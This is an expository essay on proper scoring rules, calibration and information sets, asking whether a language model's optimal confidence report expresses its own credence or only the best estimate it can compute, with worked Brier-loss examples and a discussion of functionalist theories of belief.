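# Do Optimal Confidence Reports Express a Language Model's Credence or Only the Information It Uses?

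## Scoring rules, credence and confidence reports in language models

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A model can also state how likely its answer is to be correct. Users rely on these numbers to decide which answers to check, so developers want them to be accurate. Some researchers now train models with a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the stated probability is the right one. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a number expresses the model's own degree of belief or only the best estimate the network can compute from the information it uses.

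One question in the experiments of Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asks for the name of a hare's nest. Suppose a model correctly answers "form" and reports 70% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a model has given its answer, the objective chance that the answer is correct is either 0 or 1, and any remaining uncertainty is due to the predictor's limited information or computing power. The 70% might therefore describe the model, meaning that it believes to degree 0.7 that "form" is correct. Or it might describe a class of answers, meaning that 70% of the answers that share certain features with this one are correct. Those features might include being a short answer to a question about animals and having few competing words. When a person says "70%", we usually take both to be true. For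 a network, it is an open question whether the second can be true without the first.

### Scoring a stated probability

Scoring rules come from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the old quarrel over how to grade forecasts, and introduced a score that a forecaster cannot improve by shading the truth. A scoring rule is a function that takes a stated probability and the actual outcome and returns a number. For the event "this answer is correct", let q be the stated probability, and let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The two best-known rules are then:

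- Brier loss: (q − a)²
- Logarithmic loss: −ln q if the answer is correct, −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong

Lower is better for both. Researchers who train models put a minus sign in front and call the result a reward.

Someone who assigns "form" a probability of 0.7 and reports 0.7 has a Brier loss of 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 changes those losses to 0.01 and 0.81, which raises the expected loss to 0.25. Reporting 0.5 also gives an expected loss of 0.25. In general, someone whose probability is p and who reports q has an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Under the logarithmic rule, reports of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5 have expected losses of about 0.61, 0.76 and 0.69, so overstating by 0.2 raises the expected loss more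 than understating by 0.2 does under that rule.

A rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. Both of these rules are strictly proper, but many natural-looking rules are not even proper. For example, if the penalty were the distance between q and a, a forecaster whose probability is 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 0.7 and only 0.30 by saying 1, and would do best to claim certainty.

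Much of the dispute about language models comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "the true probability". *Proper Scoring Rules and Prediction Markets* (Waggoner 2017), a set of lecture notes, treats the probability as the belief of an expert, who maximises her expected score by reporting it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel 2025) describes that use and a second one, in which a statistician fits a formula to data by minimising its average loss. With enough data and a flexible enough formula, the result is the frequency of the outcome given the features the formula uses (its information set). The same inequality makes the rule proper in both uses, even though nobody thinks the fitted formula has beliefs.

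A language model chooses its answer as well as its stated probability, so the scoring rule can affect which answer it gives. Damani and colleagues gave their model one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier loss. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p, it earns p² on average, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, would not guarantee this. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, honestly reported, would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0.

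### Calibration

Confidence reports are calibrated when they match how often the claims are true, so that 70% of the claims given 70% confidence are true. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They sort the reports into bins, often ten, find the gap in each bin between the average stated confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of reports in its bin.

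A model can be well calibrated while knowing little about which of its answers are correct. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the needed paragraphs. The trained model answered 62.1% of its test questions correctly. If it had stated 62.1% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but its reports would not have helped a user decide which answers to check. Its actual reports had a higher calibration error, 0.03, but a lower Brier loss, 0.21 compared with about 0.235 (0.621 × 0.379) for the constant report. They separated correct answers from incorrect ones to some extent. Given one of each, the correct answer had the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The improvement over the constant report was still modest, which the calibration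 error alone would not show.

For comparison, the same starting network trained only to be correct reached 63.0% accuracy, with a Brier loss and a calibration error of 0.37 each. A model with that accuracy would get the same loss and calibration error if it claimed certainty on every question.

### One network, an answer and then a confidence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a text, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of asking who directed *Fight Club*. The first draw may give "David", and the next, with "David" now part of the text, may give "Fincher". Between input and output,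 each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token.

A model produces a stated confidence by the same procedure. Kumaran and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had the open model Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions in a few words. They then showed the same network each question with its answer and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), with "Very good chance" covering 0.7 to 0.8. The activations at any token depend only on that token and the text before it, so the later request for a confidence did not affect anything the network computed up to the end of the answer. Gemma answered 77.4% of 7,858 questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.12.

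Kumaran and colleagues only prompted models for their confidence, whereas Damani and colleagues trained models to report it. Arguments about what a scoring rule elicits therefore apply directly to the trained reports and at most indirectly to the prompted ones. Even the trained reports are only loosely comparable to a human forecaster's, because a forecaster hears about the payment and decides what to say, while training on a reward adjusts the network's parameters to make better-scoring outputs more likely. The two sides disagree, among other things, about whether the trained network is in any sense responding to an incentive.

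### Three measurements of confidence

The model's report is the probability it states that its answer is correct. When the model writes this out as a number or a phrase, researchers call it verbal confidence.

Log-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the network gave to the tokens of its answer, not from a stated confidence. If "David" had probability 0.9 and "Fincher" 0.4, the whole answer had probability 0.36. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean instead, 0.6 here, so that answers do not score low just because they are long. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that this is the only one of the usual signals that exists without anybody eliciting or interpreting it. But ordinary training on text applies the logarithmic rule to predictions of the next token, so a true answer can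 have a low probability because several other wordings would have served equally well. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that token probabilities are not designed to capture the chance that the whole answer is correct. They also depend heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five models fixed and found an average score of 0.149 when only the bare question preceded the answer, and 0.732 when the prompt that had produced the answer preceded it.

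A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's activations, in this case whether the answer is correct. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's verbal confidence on the same outputs. Forecasts that the model stated with 0.93 confidence came true only 70% of the time. However, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a probe's output is hard to interpret as the model's belief, because researchers fit the probe to examples labelled with the right answers, and these labels bring in outside information. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) is similarly cautious and treats probe probabilities as estimates drawn from the network's representations.

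The three measurements often disagree about the same answer, and none of them is a credence by definition.

### Credence

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability, that is supposed to guide what its holder says and does. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 described the degree of a belief as roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Some later writers made this exact by defining credence as a willingness to bet, so that having credence 0.8 in rain tomorrow means being willing to pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. Jackson reviews the objections to this definition in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*. In the best known, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences. The monk is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest, but is indifferent to every bet on it. So bets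 can be evidence of a credence, but a credence cannot be a willingness to bet. Credence can still be understood more loosely as a state that, together with what its holder wants, helps to explain behaviour. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean a state of this kind.

For the hare question, a model with credence 0.7 in "form" should state a probability near 70% when asked. It should accept an even-odds bet on its answer, decline a bet worth taking only if its credence is above 90%, and look the word up if a mistake would be serious. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test for this kind of consistency statistically. They infer a single hidden number for each case from some of a model's responses and check whether it predicts the rest. In the most capable models they tested, verbal probabilities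 were fairly good measurements of that number.

Either credence or calibration can occur without the other. Yamin and colleagues note that a decision maker may hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. An overconfident gambler who stakes money on every hunch is an example. Conversely, Keeling and Street cite a worry among developers that a model could state calibrated probabilities by imitating a calibrated person, without having the corresponding confidence itself.

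### Three senses of "tracking"

Researchers often ask whether a model's report "tracks" its confidence, and the word covers three different relations.

A confidence report can equal a model's credence without depending on it. Suppose a model's credence happens to be 0.7 on every question in a batch, and the model habitually writes "70%" whatever the question. The report matches the credence every time, but it gives no information about the credence and would stay at 70% if the credence changed.

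The report may be informative about the credence, meaning that seeing the report helps someone guess the credence more accurately. For example, a model might report 95% for famous topics and 80% for obscure ones, based only on the topic, while its credences are 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. Higher reports go with higher credences, but the two numbers never match, and changing the credence directly would not change the report.

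Or the report may depend causally on the credence, so that changing the credence changes the report. This can hold without the other two. Suppose a model's credence is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and a hidden coin toss decides whether it reports the higher credence as "90%" and the lower as "10%", or the reverse. Whichever way the coin lands, changing the credence changes the report. But a reader who sees "90%" cannot tell which credence the model has, and neither reported number matches either credence.

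In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured analogues of equality and informativeness in 30 models, using log-probability confidence as the internal measure. On individual questions in classification tasks, the correlation between log-probability confidence and verbal confidence averaged 0.135. Models further trained to follow instructions had a slightly higher correlation than their untuned versions (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be due to chance), but a larger gap in value between the two measures and worse calibration. Zhang and colleagues do not call token probabilities the model's true uncertainty, so the weak correlation leaves open whether the verbal report tracks a credence that differs from both measures.

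Testing whether a report causally depends on an internal state requires changing that state and checking whether the report changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers insert the activation pattern for a known concept and find that the model's description of its own state changes in some conditions. In a similar test of confidence, Kumaran and colleagues copied activations from just after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same. The report therefore depends on some internal state at that position, but whether that state is a credence depends on what else it guides.

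## What the optimal report is, and when it equals the model's credence

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best policy for an agent that already has beliefs and wants a good score. Suppose instead that researchers train a network on such a rule until no available change to its reports would improve its score. The theory of scoring rules then implies that the reports match frequencies in the data. They equal the network's credence only if that credence also matches those frequencies, in a fairly demanding sense.

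### Two theorems from one inequality

The result about agents is the elicitation theorem, whose classic treatment is a 1971 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage on how to draw out a person's probabilities. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain that a forecaster whose best judgement is Q has no incentive to state anything other than Q. She works out the expected score from her own beliefs, not from how often such events actually happen, so the theorem holds even if her beliefs are badly wrong.

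Researchers train a network on its average loss over graded answers, so the best report is the conditional probability of a correct answer given the features used to produce the report. We call this result the training theorem. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if, for every joint distribution of features and outcomes, reporting the conditional probability uniquely gives the best average score. So any rule that rewards an agent for reporting honestly also fits reports to frequencies, and vice versa.

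The two theorems give different optimal reports whenever beliefs differ from frequencies. Suppose a model has credence 0.9 in each answer in a batch, but only 60% of the answers are correct. An agent with that credence expects a Brier loss of 0.09 from reporting 0.9 and 0.18 from reporting 0.6, so it reports 0.9. In the data, the average loss is 0.33 for reporting 0.9 and 0.24 for reporting 0.6, so training pushes the report towards 0.6.

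The elicitation theorem also makes assumptions about the agent. Savage ended his paper with a long list of practical difficulties, which Sono (2006) quotes at length in a Japanese commentary, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. If the payments are large, the expert's attitude to risk distorts the reports. A student competing for a single prize will try to maximise the chance of having the top score, which can call for different answers from maximising the expected score. Even a sincere person may have only a vague opinion and find it hard to put a number on it. The training theorem avoids these difficulties because it assumes nothing about what anybody wants or believes.

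Savage also warned against confusing the elicitation of opinions with the rating of experts. For rating, he was willing to count as an expert any "mechanism, possibly with human components" that produces numbers for us to use in place of our own probabilities. One crude way to choose between such experts is to pick the one whose past opinions would have earned us the most, and we can do this however we obtained the opinions. Training a network seems closer to this kind of rating than to elicitation. The training procedure adjusts the parameters towards settings whose reports score better. A high score is evidence that the reports are useful, but it doesn't establish that they are the network's opinions.

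### Information sets

The best report depends on what the report is allowed to use. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, make this precise. Let F be an information set, let a be the outcome (1 or 0, as before), and let r* be the conditional probability P(a = 1 | F). Write S(q, a) for the loss from reporting q. For a yes-or-no outcome, their Theorem 3 says that if S is strictly proper and g is any report that depends only on F, then

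E[S(r*, a)] ≤ E[S(g, a)]

where E means the average over all cases. The two sides are equal only if g and r* agree in every case, apart from exceptions with total probability zero. In words, the conditional probability given the information set is the one best report that the information set allows. The same inequality holds within each group of cases that share the same features, so the optimal report doesn't sacrifice accuracy on one group to gain it on another.

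Their Corollary 4 compares two information sets. If G contains everything in F and perhaps more, and r*(F) and r*(G) are the optimal reports for each, then

E[S(r*(G), a)] ≤ E[S(r*(F), a)]

so extra information never makes the optimal score worse. Suppose G consists of F together with some further features H. The two losses are then equal exactly when a and H are conditionally independent given F, meaning that H says nothing about whether the answer is correct beyond what F already says. If H says anything more at all, a strictly proper rule rewards its use.

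Calibration checks cannot detect this difference. Holzmann and Eulert work with "value at risk", the loss that a portfolio should exceed on, say, 1% of days. Suppose one forecaster ignores all recent data and another uses the latest returns. If both have specified their models correctly, losses exceed each forecast on 1% of days, and only the average score distinguishes the two forecasters. Similarly, a calibrated confidence report could be based on almost any features of a question and answer.

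### What it costs to report the credence

With the Brier loss, we can calculate exactly how much a network loses by reporting its credence. Let c be a credence that the network can compute from the features in F, and let r* again be the optimal report for F. Write c − a as (c − r*) + (r* − a), square it and take the average:

E[(c − a)²] = E[(c − r*)²] + 2E[(c − r*)(r* − a)] + E[(r* − a)²]

The middle term is zero. Among cases with the same features, c − r* is a constant, and r* − a averages to zero because r* is the share of those cases in which the answer is correct. Therefore

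E[(c − a)²] − E[(r* − a)²] = E[(r* − c)²]

A network that reports its credence can improve its average score by switching to the optimal report, and the improvement is exactly the mean squared gap between the two. The same holds for other proper rules, with a different measure of distance. For the logarithmic rule, the improvement is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows without limit as the credence approaches certainty in answers that are sometimes wrong.

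The gap can arise in two ways. Let m(c) be the share of correct answers among all the cases in which the credence is c. Then

E[(r* − c)²] = E[(m(c) − c)²] + E[(r* − m(c))²]

The term with m(c) − c measures miscalibration, and is zero if the credence is calibrated. The term with r* − m(c) is zero if all answers with the same credence have the same chance of being correct, whatever their other available features. This condition, called outcome sufficiency, is the equality condition from Holzmann and Eulert's corollary, with the credence as the smaller information set. The optimal report equals the credence if and only if the credence is calibrated and outcome sufficiency holds.

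Outcome sufficiency is a much stronger requirement than calibration, and people often fail to meet it. Someone may feel equally sure of two phone numbers, only one of which has repeated digits, even though a record of their past mistakes would show that they misremember such numbers more often. Their confidence could be calibrated on average and still leave out something they could have taken into account.

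### A worked example

Suppose a model answers quiz questions from memory. Its recall is either strong or weak, and the answer process relies on it entirely. Type B questions are about things with easily confused names, and type A questions are not. Type affects how often the model is right, but noticing that a question is type B doesn't suggest a better answer, so the answer process doesn't use the type. The four combinations of recall and type are equally likely.

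Suppose the answer process's credence in its answer is 0.8 when recall is strong and 0.4 when it is weak. The table gives the share of correct answers for each combination of recall and type, and the optimal reports given recall alone, type alone, and both.

| Recall | Type | Share correct | Report from recall | Report from type | Report from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
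| Strong | B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Weak | A | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Weak | B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| **Brier loss** | | | 0.20 | 0.2175 | 0.1775 |

Only the report from recall equals the credence, but all three reports are perfectly calibrated. For example, the report from recall is 0.80 when recall is strong. The model is right 95% of the time in half of those cases and 65% of the time in the other half, which averages to 80%. All three reports also have a lower loss than a constant report of 0.60, which would have a loss of 0.24.

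The report based on type carries no information about the credence, because type and recall are independent. It can even rank answers in the opposite order from the credence. For example, it gives 0.75 to a weakly recalled answer of type A, where the model's credence is 0.4, and 0.45 to a strongly recalled answer of type B, where the credence is 0.8. So a report can make optimal use of its information set, be perfectly calibrated and be somewhat helpful to users without tracking the credence in any of the three senses.

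The report from both features never equals the credence, but a reader who knows the table can work out the credence from it, because 0.95 and 0.65 occur only with strong recall, and 0.55 and 0.25 only with weak recall. If the report is computed from recall and type as the table describes, it also depends causally on the recall strength that fixes the credence. Its advantage over reporting the credence is 0.20 − 0.1775 = 0.0225, which equals the mean squared gap between the two reports, since they differ by 0.15 in every row. The credence here is already calibrated, so the whole gap comes from the failure of outcome sufficiency.

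If the credence is instead overconfident, at 0.9 for strong recall and 0.6 for weak recall, and the rest of the example is unchanged, reporting it gives a Brier loss of 0.225. Changing the reports to 0.8 and 0.4, which requires only recall, lowers the loss to 0.20. Reports that also use the question type can lower it to 0.1775. Of the total reduction of 0.0475, 0.025 comes from correcting the overconfidence and 0.0225 from using the question type.

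An honest agent with the same beliefs would not make either correction, and would keep reporting 0.9 and 0.6 until experience changed its beliefs. It expects a loss of 0.09 on strongly recalled answers and 0.24 on weakly recalled ones. The average, 0.165, is lower than the loss of even the best report in the table.

The calculation treats the credence as fixed, but training on the report could change it, because a network uses many of the same parameters to answer and to report. If the gap between the report and the credence closes, we can't tell from the score alone whether the report changed, the credence changed, or both did. Adding a reward for correct answers, as Damani and colleagues did with the Brier loss, would not necessarily close the gap. That reward would encourage the answer process to use the question type only if doing so led to better answers, and a feature can help predict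 a mistake without helping to find the right answer.

### Questions with fixed answers

The success rates so far have been for kinds of question, but as Damani and colleagues point out, a particular answer is either right or wrong. Unless the question was ambiguous or the answer disputed, an unlimited reader who saw the exact question and answer would report 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and would have a Brier loss of zero.

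The network receives the exact wording, so the wording is in its information set in Holzmann and Eulert's sense. By their theorem, the optimal report for "form" as the name of a hare's nest is then 100%, which is a problem for the claim that it is 70%. To make sense of an optimum between 0 and 1, we have to limit what the network can do with the text as well as which text it receives.

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, illustrates the problem with a bet on whether the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829, is prime. The number itself settles the matter, but someone doing mental arithmetic can only notice a few things. About 6% of numbers of that size are prime, and this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Taking those facts into account, Kosoy arrives at about 22%. (It is not prime: 7614829 = 271 × 28099.)

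Kosoy defines the idea precisely as the best estimate that a fast program can produce, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. An estimator is optimal if no other fast program has a noticeably lower mean squared error over a given population of problems. Under certain conditions, such estimators are calibrated. For example, of the cases to which an estimator gives a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, roughly 60% to 80% are true, provided that such cases are common enough.

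The optimal estimate can even be uninformative about a question with a definite answer. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. For some of these, no fast program can guess a certain property of the input from the output better than chance. Kosoy shows that, if such functions exist, there are problems for which the best fast estimator always outputs 50%.

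The probability then depends on the question, the population of problems and the limits of the computation. I could change the 22% by choosing a different population of numbers or allowing time for more divisions, though 7614829 would stay the same. The same is true of the 70% for "form".

### Usable information

Information theory usually ignores the cost of computation, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that doesn't. They start with a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use. The observer's remaining uncertainty about an outcome Y after seeing an input X is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any member of the family can achieve:

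H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that predictors in the family V can achieve when predicting Y from X (strictly an infimum, since there may be no member that reaches it). The usable information in X about Y is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without the input. This equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but it can be far less if V is smaller.

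In the quiz example, let Y be whether the answer is correct. The usable information about Y depends on what a predictor can extract, even when every predictor receives the same text and model. A predictor that can extract only the question type obtains 0.07 bits, one that can extract only recall strength obtains 0.12 bits, and one that can extract both obtains 0.21 bits. An unlimited predictor, which could check every answer, would obtain all 0.97 bits.

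In Shannon's theory, processing an input cannot increase the information it contains about anything else, but processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues' main example is an encrypted message. The encrypted text and the plain text may contain the same Shannon information about an enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing until somebody decrypts it. Similarly, a layer of a neural network may turn features that are hard to extract from the text into features the next layer can easily use.

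*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses this measure, which it describes as an observer-relative generalization of Shannon information, along with a version for individual cases. The value for an individual case can be negative because an optimal report is optimal only on average. A negative value means that the predictor would have done better in that case by ignoring the input. Suppose a strongly recalled answer turns out to be wrong. If the report from recall gave a probability of 0.2 that the answer was wrong, and the constant report gave 0.4, the value for that case is −1 bit.

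### What training can be expected to find

When the available predictors are restricted, the best one may not be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Half the cases are negative, with a feature x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive case is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 in the middle, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve, which can't match these steps. The curve with the lowest logarithmic loss is badly miscalibrated, even though logistic regression could also predict 0.5 for every case, which would be perfectly calibrated.

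The choice of scoring rule also matters when a model can give only certain reports. If every report is available, all strictly proper rules agree on the best one. Suppose, however, that a model can say only 0.6 or 0.9, and the true frequency is 0.76. The expected Brier loss is lower for 0.9 (0.202 against 0.208), but the expected logarithmic loss is lower for 0.6 (0.61 against 0.63). Waghmare and Ziegel note more generally that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

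Błasiok and colleagues also show that, for a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment to its reports afterwards would lower its loss. An adjustment here can be any function of the report, such as changing every 0.9 to 0.8. Savage described an extreme failure of this condition in a passage that Sono quotes. His "perfect fool" is an expert who always gives a tiny probability to whatever actually happens, and to nothing else. For a yes-or-no question, replacing each of the fool's reports q with 1 − q would make them almost perfect.

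There is an approximate version for cases in which only fairly smooth adjustments are possible. Let the post-processing gap be the most that such an adjustment could reduce the Brier loss. Błasiok and colleagues measure miscalibration with a "smooth calibration error", which is the largest average product of the forecasting error and a smooth, bounded function of the report. They prove that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

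In the quiz example, the overconfident credences of 0.9 and 0.6 have a post-processing gap of 0.025 and a smooth calibration error of 0.15, so both inequalities hold (0.0225 ≤ 0.025 ≤ 0.30).

A deep network can make a simple adjustment of this kind with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a well-trained network should therefore have made any easy improvements already and be close to calibrated. But those improvements have to lower its loss on new data, not only on the training set. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly but had much higher loss on new images, and they were often poorly calibrated.

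This explains why a trained report might be calibrated whether or not it equals the credence. All three reports in the quiz example have a post-processing gap of zero, and no function of 0.8 and 0.4 can distinguish type A from type B.

We need a stronger result to tell whether training would also make the report use the question type. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) considers adjustments that depend on the input as well as the report. An "auditor" is a function with values between −1 and 1. If the product of the auditor and the forecaster's error averages β, then adding β times the auditor to the report and limiting the result to the range from 0 to 1 lowers the Brier loss by at least β².

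An auditor that is +1 for type A and −1 for type B can correct the report from recall. That report is 0.15 too low for type A and 0.15 too high for type B, so β is 0.15. The adjustment changes 0.8 to 0.95 for type A and 0.65 for type B, and changes 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.25. The result is exactly the report from both features, and the loss falls by 0.15² = 0.0225. The paper proves that for suitable network sizes, networks with close to the lowest possible loss leave little for small auditing networks to correct. If the question type is easy to compute, a report that ignores it is unlikely to be the best one available.

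The lemma also gives a condition under which the squared-gap identity approximately holds despite limits on computation. The identity requires the term E[(c − r*)(r* − a)] to be zero, which can fail if r* is only the best report in a restricted family. But the difference c − r* can serve as an auditor. If the network can compute that difference and make the resulting adjustment, and no such adjustment would lower its loss by more than ε, then the term is at most √ε in size. The extra loss from reporting the credence is then within 2√ε of the mean squared gap. The identity is therefore a reasonable approximation for a network that has exhausted the easy improvements, but it may not be for a badly trained or very small one.

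These theorems are about networks that minimise the loss, or nearly do, and they don't guarantee that training will find one. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on real language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They reasoned that if a model gave "Paris" too often, it could lower its training loss by reducing the probability of every wording of that answer, but only if it could estimate, before it began to answer, how likely it was to say "Paris".

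Their theory therefore predicts that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are calibrated when they can easily predict their own answers. It makes no such prediction for models after reinforcement learning, or for models that reason step by step before answering. In tests on four datasets with models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, only base models that answered with a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. I think this is fairly good evidence that training removes errors that are easy for the network to detect. But Nakkiran and colleagues proved only part of the argument. They also measured confidence by the spread of a model's answers, so their results apply to trained confidence reports only by analogy.

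A stated confidence can also use information that the answer could not, because the network produces it later, after processing its finished answer and perhaps some written reasoning. Xu and colleagues' encryption example shows that additional computation can make more information usable even without new evidence. The quiz model might not recognise a question as type B until it has processed its own answer. The optimal report for a strongly recalled answer would then be 0.65, although the credence that determined the answer was 0.8.

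## The view that an optimal report expresses the model's credence

Papers on confidence training often describe a well-trained report as the model's own degree of belief. Their theorems establish much less than this, and the best argument for the description comes from the philosophy of mind.

### What two training papers prove

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, introduce a loss that, by their account, gives a model the right incentive to "report its true probability of being correct". The model writes an answer and then a confidence from 0% to 100%, and the loss applies to the probabilities that the network assigns to the 101 possible confidence tokens. Let wᵢ be the probability of token i, let N be the top of the scale (here 100), and let a be the outcome (1 or 0), as before. The loss is

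Σ wᵢ (a − i/N)²

which is the Brier loss averaged over the reports that the model might give. If η is the probability of a correct answer given the question, the expected loss is

η(1 − η) + Σ wᵢ (i/N − η)²

The model therefore minimizes its expected loss by putting all the probability on the token closest to η. If η is 0.7, a model that always reports 70% has an expected loss of 0.21, while one that reports 60% half the time and 80% the other half has an expected loss of 0.22.

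This result removes one doubt about verbal confidence. Keeling and Street point out that a program draws each report at random from the network's distribution, so even if the model has a credence, chance partly determines whether the report matches it. But a model at the optimum of this loss would always give the same number for the same question, unless two or more numbers tie.

However, η is a success rate, and the proof does not require the network to believe anything. In Li and colleagues' tests, the model always chose its most probable token, so it had only one possible answer to each question. Taken literally, η was therefore always 0 or 1, and a report of 70% could be the best one only because of the network's computational limits.

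Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use more of the vocabulary of belief. They compare the report to a bet, which should be larger when the belief behind it is stronger. They call the reported number, q, the "subjective probability" that the model assigns to its answer being correct. They distinguish it from an "epistemic probability", p*, which is the chance that the answer is correct given the model's "internal knowledge state". With a logarithmic reward, the expected reward for reporting q is

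p* ln q + (1 − p*) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this function is p*/q − (1 − p*)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p*. The calculation would be the same if p* were the success rate given other features, such as the question's topic and length, so only the definition of p* connects the calculation to the model's information.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also say they train the subjective probability to match the epistemic one. On that description, training changes what the model believes, whereas an honest forecaster paid by the logarithmic rule reports a belief she already has.

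On trivia questions, the training reduced the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from 0.35 to 0.02. The model gave a correct answer higher confidence than an incorrect one 59% of the time before training and 86% afterwards, counting ties as half. The trained reports therefore contain information about which answers are correct, but whether they express a belief depends on what a belief is.

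### The functionalist argument

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Keeling and Street consider this the simplest way to make sense of the idea that people and language models could have the same kind of credence. A functionalist can defend the credence reading in four steps:

1. A credence is whatever state serves as a system's best estimate, available to guide what it says and does.
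2. A trained network has one body of activations, and it computes all its outputs from them.
3. An optimal report makes the best use the network can make of anything in those activations that bears on whether the answer is correct.
4. So the network has no further belief about the answer for the report to miss.

Two traditions that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe in *AI Wellbeing* support the first step. According to dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if the belief were true. For example, someone who believes that a café is open is disposed to walk there when she wants coffee. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. For Dennett, if we can predict a system well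 by treating it as a rational agent, it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Neither view requires any particular internal structure, so the fact that nobody has found a separate store of credences inside the network does not count against either.

These theories of belief extend naturally to degrees of belief. In a blog post on whether language models have beliefs, Wilder appeals to Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough acts as if it were maximising expected utility according to some set of probabilities. We can call those probabilities the agent's beliefs. Wilder adds that a belief should summarise all the agent's information about the matter. An optimal report summarises all the model's information about whether the answer is correct, within the limits of what the network can compute.

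Dennett restricts this definition of belief to cases where attributing the belief explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This condition is meant to exclude cases such as a thermometer, which behaves as if it believed that the room was cold. The strongest evidence that language models meet the condition comes from Smolin and Wilder. They asked nine models for 16 responses, including probability estimates, decisions and bets, to each of 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was screening for kidney disease. In the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other responses more than 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the remaining responses. Allowing for a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions, although it should have if a separate belief had been guiding the decisions.

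That result supports the fourth step for capable models, although the weaker models were much less coherent. Smolin and Wilder also only prompted the models for probabilities. They asked about outside events, such as whether a patient had the disease, and a model could be coherent about those events without being coherent about its own answers.

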